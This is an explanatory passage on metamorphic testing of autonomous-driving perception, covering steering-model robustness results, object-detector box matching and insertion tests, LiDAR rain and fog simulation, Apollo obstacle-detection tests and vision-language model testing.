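| Training method | SullyChen, clear | SullyChen, unseen | A2D2, clear | A2D2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
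| Clear images only | 86.2 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 59.4 |
| AdvBN | 79.5 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 70.6 |
| MaxUp | 79.2 | 73.5 | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| AugMix | 86.2 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | 87.4 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 75.3 |
| AutoJoin | 89.5 | 81.9 | 84.7 | 80.3 |

On the SullyChen dataset, MaxUp, which trains on the most harmful of several altered versions of each image, lost 7 points on clear images and gained 6 on images with unseen effects. A car that mostly drives in good weather would do worse overall with that change. AdvBN, which disturbs the network's internal features, lost nearly as much on clear images and gained almost nothing on unseen effects. AutoJoin improved on both kinds of images in both datasets.

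These losses are hard to reproduce. Shen and colleagues measured a loss of 5.2 points for AugMix on clear SullyChen images, while Villarreal and colleagues found practically no change with the same dataset and network design. Differences in training setup probably explain the gap. A developer would have to measure the loss for each model, preferably by counting failures in clear weather as well as averaging the errors.

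### How far the evidence reaches toward real weather

The "unseen" snow and fog in these two studies are image filters. Shen and colleagues chose their basic distortions partly because combinations of them can imitate weather. They say water drops, blur and whitening can approximate snow or frost, so training on blur and brightness changes already exposes a model to some of the same effects. A filter also doesn't reproduce the way real snow hides lane markings.

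The 20-point gain on unaltered Waymo images, which include varied weather and light, is the closest result to a test on real weather. But that figure covers the entire test set, so it doesn't show whether the model improved in rain or only on dry roads. Separate accuracy figures for each kind of weather would help answer this.

Diffusion models can produce a wider range of training images than simple filters. Baresi and colleagues used diffusion-generated images both to test driving models and to retrain them. They identified 52 conditions that should not change the correct steering, and ranked them by their measured distance from the original training images. A developer could use this ranking for a demanding test of transfer by retraining a model on the closest conditions, such as summer and afternoon scenes, and testing it on the most distant ones, such as dust storms and night.

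To test a retrained steering model in real rain, a tester can run the old and retrained models on the same rainy images and compare their errors. The images need to come from real drives with logged steering angles, on roads that aren't in the training data. Footage of the same roads in sun isn't needed.

*RealWeather* (2026) presents a video generator that learns from real weather footage and can convert clear scenes to bad weather or the reverse. Its training penalizes changes to parts of the scene that matter for safety. Converting bad weather to clear could be especially useful for metamorphic testing. A tester could start with a real rainy drive and generate the clear version, so the difficult image would be real and come with the driver's actual steering angle.

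Developers may also be able to make a model less sensitive to appearance without retraining it on every kind of weather. *The Constant Eye* (2026) describes driving systems that plan a path using features from DINO, a vision network already trained on a large collection of images. In its examples, an existing system, DiffusionDrive, planned paths that varied widely and departed from those of expert drivers when the appearance of the images changed. With DINO features, its paths stayed stable and close to the experts'. Another system, GTRS, often gave high confidence scores to unsafe paths when the images changed, while its DINO version still identified where the car could drive.

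## How does the method work for object detectors and LiDAR?

An object detector finds the cars, pedestrians and signs in an image. Instead of a single angle, it outputs a list of objects, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "car" and a confidence score. The detector normally leaves out objects whose score falls below a cutoff. A tester can still add rain to an image and check that the detector finds the same objects, but must also decide which boxes in the two outputs represent the same object, how far a box may move, and whether an object may appear or disappear.

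### Matching the boxes

Testers match boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high around a car. In the rainy version of the image, it draws a box of the same size 20 pixels farther right. The two boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000. The IoU is therefore 0.67, which is above the common minimum of 0.5, so the car passes.

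A box that keeps its size can slide sideways by a third of its width before the IoU falls to 0.5. That is 33 pixels for this car but only 7 for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide, so the tolerance in pixels is smaller for smaller objects.

The tester also needs a rule for boxes without a match. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, distinguish three errors:

- A missing object is one whose correct box overlaps no reported box at all.
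- A false detection is a reported box that overlaps no correct box.
- A location error is an overlap with an IoU of 0.5 or less.

As written, these definitions don't count some missed objects as errors. If a detector overlooks a car parked partly behind another, the missed car's box still overlaps the box around the car in front, so the miss doesn't count as a missing object. It doesn't count as a location error either, because the overlapping box already belongs to a correct detection. Matching each reported box to at most one object, and counting every unmatched object as missing, avoids this problem.

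### Which parts of the output should change

Adding rain or noise, or changing the brightness, should leave the detector's list of detected objects unchanged. When the tester shifts the image, Hu and colleagues require the boxes to move by the same amount, while their classes, their sizes and the set of objects stay the same. If the picture moves 40 pixels to the right, the left edge of a box at pixel 100 should move to pixel 140. The tester shifts the original boxes to match before calculating the IoU and drops any object that has left the picture. Shifts are fairer tests for detectors than for steering models because the tester can calculate the correct box but not the correct steering angle.

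Some edits should also change the predicted class. If the tester recolors a red traffic light green, the detector should keep the box in the same place but switch its class from red to green. *TigAug* (2025) is a tool that alters images to test traffic-light detection.

Hu and colleagues tested the invariant relation on YOLOv4, a widely used detector, by adding noise that was invisible according to their visibility formula. The detector then misclassified a sign as a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original image. Both differences violate the relation, although the second is an improvement. As with DeepRoad's rule, the comparison alone doesn't show which output is wrong.

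In *Metamorphic Test-Based Robustness Evaluation of Object Detection Models in Safety Critical Systems*, Suh, Lee and colleagues trained three YOLOv5 detectors and altered their test images with rain, snow, glare, blur, darkness, tilt and rotation. They measured how often an altered image gave the same result as the original.

| Detector | Accuracy (mAP) | Unchanged results |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 98.2% | 86.1% |
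| Pedestrians | 93.2% | 35.8% |
| Traffic signs | 67.8% | 36.9% |

The pedestrian detector was accurate on ordinary images but very inconsistent on altered ones. However, the rotations went up to 175 degrees, which turns a pedestrian almost upside down. Rotation to the left was this detector's worst category. Suh and colleagues also don't specify how much overlap counted as the same result. The 35.8% therefore reflects both real weaknesses in the detector and unfair tests.

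Smaller changes can also affect detectors in complete driving systems. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023), Zhang, Towey and colleagues changed the brightness of parts of a scene and found that Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, detected obstacles inconsistently.

### Pasting in an extra object

A tester can also add an object and check that the detector still finds all the others. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a tool called MetaOD that does this as follows:

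1. Cut objects out of 1,000 photographs with a segmentation network, and discard the smallest 90% of the cutouts.
2. Run the detector on a new photograph. For each class it finds, choose a cutout of the same class that looks similar, and resize it to match.
3. Paste the cutout near an existing object without covering anything. Make ten such images for every object the detector found.
4. Run the detector again, ignore the pasted object and compare the remaining detections with the original ones.
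5. If an insertion causes a violation, move the pasted object toward the middle of the group of objects and look for further positions that cause one.

Wang and Su ignore the pasted object because a poorly blended cutout may be hard to recognize. They treat the original detections as correct and score the new detections against them using mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. Average precision combines precision and recall across all confidence levels, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the classes. MetaOD counts a violation whenever mAP is below 100%.

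The rule is better at catching lost objects than false detections. If a detector found four cars before the insertion and finds only three of them afterward, recall is at most 75% and the test fails. But average precision ranks boxes by confidence, so a false detection that ranks below all the real cars doesn't lower it.

Wang and Su tested commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, along with four public models, on 500 everyday photographs. They report violations in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%. The published totals add up only if they counted moved objects that caused violations and left out those that didn't. Without the moved objects, 28,959 of 282,820 insertions caused violations, or about 10%.

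In a preliminary experiment, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused errors 17% of the time, compared with 10% at random positions. The detectors evidently use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

Some of these violations may reflect very small changes in a detector's output. If the confidence cutoff is 0.5 and a car's score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the car disappears from the list. Wang and Su don't report the original confidence scores of the lost objects. A tester could exclude such cases by counting a loss only when the original score was well above the cutoff.

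The MetaOD study also tested whether images that had caused violations were useful for training. It trained a small detector on 900 road images, then continued the training in three ways. With only the original images, the detector's mAP was 9.3. Adding 900 images that had caused violations raised it to 10.5, while adding 900 MetaOD images chosen without checking for violations lowered it to 8.6. This suggests that the choice of images matters more than their number, but the test set had only 100 images, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence. Each altered image also kept the labels of its original. If the pasted car had no label, training would have penalized the detector for finding it.

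### Confident detections can be fragile

Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, investigated which objects a detector is most likely to lose. They pasted other objects around each one, typically 500 times at five distances, and calculated its failure rate:

$$F_r = \frac{\text{number of failed tests}}{\text{number of tests}}$$

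They also measured the detector's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Uncertainty is low if the predicted box and class hardly change between runs. They scored accuracy separately, multiplying the probability of the correct class by the predicted box's IoU with the labeled box. They used only objects that scored above 0.7, which left 183,361 from the COCO collection of everyday photographs.

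Objects with high accuracy scores failed less often, as expected. But among objects with similar scores, those with low uncertainty failed more often. A safety monitor that raises an alarm only when the detector is uncertain could therefore miss many of these failures. The uncertain objects may have failed less often partly because most of them were photographed in cluttered scenes, where adding an object changes the surroundings less than it does in an empty scene.

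Retraining on photographs with three objects pasted at positions that had caused failures lowered the average failure rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. Pasting three objects at random positions left it almost unchanged, at 14.1%. Even with the better method, 26% of objects failed more often than before retraining. The tests after retraining also appear to have used the same photographs, so the gain on new scenes may be smaller.

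### Random points in Apollo's LiDAR data

Each laser pulse that returns to a LiDAR sensor becomes a point in space, and the points together form a point cloud. A LiDAR detector draws three-dimensional boxes, so the tester calculates IoU from volumes instead of areas. For a car two meters wide, a box that is half a meter too far to one side but otherwise correct has an IoU of 0.6.

Zhou and Sun found errors in Apollo's obstacle detection and reported them eight days before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 (Liu, Luu and colleagues, *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Uber used its own software, so Zhou and Sun's experiment isn't evidence about the cause of that crash.

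Apollo uses a map to remove points outside the drivable area, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then looks for obstacles among the remaining points. Extra points outside the area should therefore never make an obstacle disappear. If $O$ is the set of obstacles in the original point cloud and $O'$ the set after adding points, the relation is

$$O \subseteq O'$$

Zhou and Sun ran three tests, each with 1,000 point clouds from a real drive:

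| Random points added | Tests in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

Each point cloud normally had more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1%. The added points affected the detection of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. In one case, adding only ten points caused the detector to miss a pedestrian.

This relation is stronger than most in the steering tests because it follows from Baidu's own description of the software and requires no judgment about good driving. The check was also lenient because it compared only the number of obstacles, so a test passed if one obstacle vanished and another appeared. But some of the vanished obstacles may have been false detections. Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested retraining on altered data.

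Small measurement errors can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) tests four research models and the one in Apollo. Random shifts of less than two centimeters changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%. Larger, more targeted shifts changed it by up to 23.5%. Two centimeters is within the ordinary error of many sensors, so a detector should tolerate such shifts.

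### Simulating rain, fog and snow in a point cloud

Photo filters don't work on point clouds, so researchers calculate what the weather would do to each laser pulse. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, model the power that returns from an object at distance $R$ as

$$P_0 = \frac{\rho\, e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the object's reflectivity and $\alpha$ describes how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light. The factor of 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog or rain twice, on the way out and on the way back. In the fog from the earlier camera example, with a density of 0.03 per meter, 22% of the light from an object 50 meters away reaches a camera. Only 5% of a LiDAR pulse survives the round trip.

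The model deletes a point if the returning power is too weak for the sensor to detect. Kilic and colleagues derive the minimum detectable power from the sensor's maximum range, which is 120 meters for the LiDAR they simulated. By their formula, the sensor can detect an object with a reflectivity of 0.5 up to about 89 meters away in clear air, but only about 33 meters in this fog.

Rain dims the pulse much less. Kilic and colleagues cite a formula that gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.0015 per meter for rain falling at 10 millimeters an hour, so 86% of the light survives the trip to an object 50 meters away and back. But a large raindrop close to the sensor can reflect more light than the object behind it. For each point in the original cloud, LISA therefore works as follows:

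1. Calculate the power returning from the object.
2. Place random drops in the laser beam, with sizes and numbers that depend on how hard it is raining.
3. Calculate the power returning from each drop and find the strongest.
4. If the strongest drop outshines the object, move the point to the drop's distance. If neither is strong enough to detect, delete the point.
5. Otherwise keep the point, reduce its brightness and add a small random error to its distance. The error is larger when the signal is weaker.

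Kilic and colleagues simulate snow the same way, with different particles. Fog droplets are so small and numerous that the simulation calculates only their average effect, which removes distant points and blurs the others.

Real fog also creates false points. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, add the echo from the fog itself to the weakened echo from the object:

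$$P_{fog}(R) = e^{-2\alpha R_0} P_{clear}(R) + P_{soft}(R)$$

Here $R_0$ is the distance to the object and $P_{soft}$ is the light that the fog scatters back. The sensor records the strongest peak. In one of their examples, thick fog produces a stronger echo than an object 30 meters away, so the point moves from the object to the fog near the car. Many false points appear where the land beside the road is open, but few appear where a hill close to the road returns a strong echo. Hahner and colleagues show the same pattern in a real recording. A test that leaves out the fog's echo can't show whether a detector mistakes fog for an obstacle.

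Kilic and colleagues compared the effects of simulated and real rain on three detectors, using data from Waymo's cars. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) for vehicles. The last column shows the result in real rain after retraining on simulated rain.

| Detector | Clear | Simulated rain | Real rain | Real rain, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 45.7 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 31.8 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
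| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 35.4 | 42.2 | 45.0 |

All three detectors did worse in the simulated rain than in the real rain. The simulation's physics could still be right, because the real rain fell on other scenes and was perhaps lighter. Kilic and colleagues note that no public dataset shows the same objects in the same places in both clear weather and rain. The choice of simulator clearly matters. SECOND scored 50.8 in rain simulated with one older method and 10.6 with another. Depending on the method, a tester could conclude that rain barely affects the detector or that it makes the detector almost useless.

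The retraining result is more useful because it comes from real rain, which the steering experiments lacked. All three detectors improved, by 2.3 to 5.7 points. Retraining with the harshest simulator cut Part-A²'s score by 14 points but gave PV-RCNN its best result, 46.7, so more realistic rain doesn't always make better training data. These experiments score detectors against human labels. To turn them into metamorphic tests, a tester would compare the boxes a detector predicts for each clear point cloud with those it predicts for the rainy version.

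### Testing cameras and LiDAR together

Many cars combine camera and LiDAR data, so a change to the scene must match in both. Gao and colleagues do this by inserting three-dimensional models of cars. Their tool finds the road surface, chooses a place where the new car won't collide with anything, and renders it for the camera. It then traces virtual laser beams to calculate which LiDAR points the car would produce, and removes the points behind it.

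They measured consistency by projecting the inserted car's LiDAR box onto the image and calculating its IoU with the camera box. The average IoU was 0.82, but it was 0.01 when they combined MetaOD with a separate tool for LiDAR, because each tool put its car in a different place. A detector that reported only one of those cars might be working correctly.

The relation is stricter than MetaOD's because the detector must find the inserted car as well as the original objects. The tool keeps an insertion only if it makes the detector's errors worse, with extra weight for missed objects and for errors close to the car. Gao and colleagues found hundreds of errors in tests of three combined systems, one camera detector, and one LiDAR detector. However, the tool starts from human labels, so an object that a detector had already missed in the original scene can also count as an error.

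Retraining raised average precision by 24% on average. The team generated 1,000 tests for each system, retrained it on 20% of them and measured the gain on the rest. Because the training and evaluation images came from the same generator, the gain may come partly from learning what inserted cars look like, as may also have happened with DeepTest's rain images. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examines the related problem of how well systems that combine sensors cope with faults.

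### When an object is really gone

Fog that hides a distant car barely affects the correct steering angle, but it changes the correct list of objects. Kilic and colleagues point out that bad weather can delete entire objects from a point cloud. If no laser pulse returns from a car, the detector is right not to report it, and a test that counted the missing car as an error would be producing a false positive.

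When simulating weather in LiDAR data, a tester can count how many of an object's points remain and exclude objects with too few. Gao and colleagues use a similar rule when an inserted car blocks the view, ignoring any object more than 90% hidden. Camera images have no such simple count, so the tester would need a limit based on what people can still recognize, like the one Hu and colleagues measured for cars.

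Image generators can also erase objects, as DeepRoad warned, and small ones are especially at risk. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 50 meters away would be about 19 pixels tall and 6 wide in a Udacity image. After DeepRoad's resizing, the pedestrian is about 9 by 3 pixels, roughly 0.03% of the picture, and takes up only about two grid positions in the latent code. Erasing the pedestrian hardly changes the average pixel error, so the cycle-consistency loss does little to prevent it. A steering model might not need that pedestrian, but a detector test would count a missed detection for someone who is no longer in the image. The tester should therefore check that every labeled object is still in the generated image before running the test.

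Comparing several strengths of the same weather can avoid some of these false positives. Liu and colleagues used this approach to test the steering models Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn on the Udacity images. Most of their 75 relations compare altered scenes with each other, such as light rain with heavy rain, or a red car ahead with a blue one. Going from light to heavy rain caused violations in 51.5% of tests for Rambo and 15.1% for Autumn. Changing the car ahead from red to blue, which should make no difference, caused violations in 36.0% of tests for Chauffeur.

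Two details make these rates hard to interpret. The tolerance was very small, apparently a change of 0.04 in the model's output, which is a third of the variation in the human driver's steering on a straight road. When the team made the tolerance ten times larger, Chauffeur's average violation rate fell from 22.0% to 0.4%. Also, in the paper's list of conditions, the formula for the rain and color relations counts a violation when the steering changes too little. But the reported rates generally rise with heavier rain, which suggests that the team counted changes that were too large.

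For a detector, the same idea leads to a relation that allows objects to disappear:

$$O_{heavy} \subseteq O_{light} \subseteq O_{clear}$$

A detector may stop reporting a car as fog thickens and hides it. But if the detector finds the car in heavy fog and misses it in light fog, the miss is probably an error, because light fog hides less of the car. The relation can't catch a detector that loses objects too early as fog thickens, so testers would still need a visibility limit to catch those errors.

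### Models that answer in words

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. Testers can't compare text by matching bounding boxes. The model might output "slow down for the cyclist" for one image and "a cyclist is ahead, reduce speed" for the other, so the tester must either decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing or restrict the model to a fixed set of answers.

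*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applies metamorphic relations to two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP. Its tool, MetaVLM, searches for combinations of image changes, such as rotation, scaling and shear, that cause violations. For BLIP, scaling alone gave a violation rate of 38.1% with the guided search and 2.9% with random choices. Underwater images differ too much from road scenes for these rates to apply to cars. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) introduces a benchmark for the robustness of vision-language models in driving.
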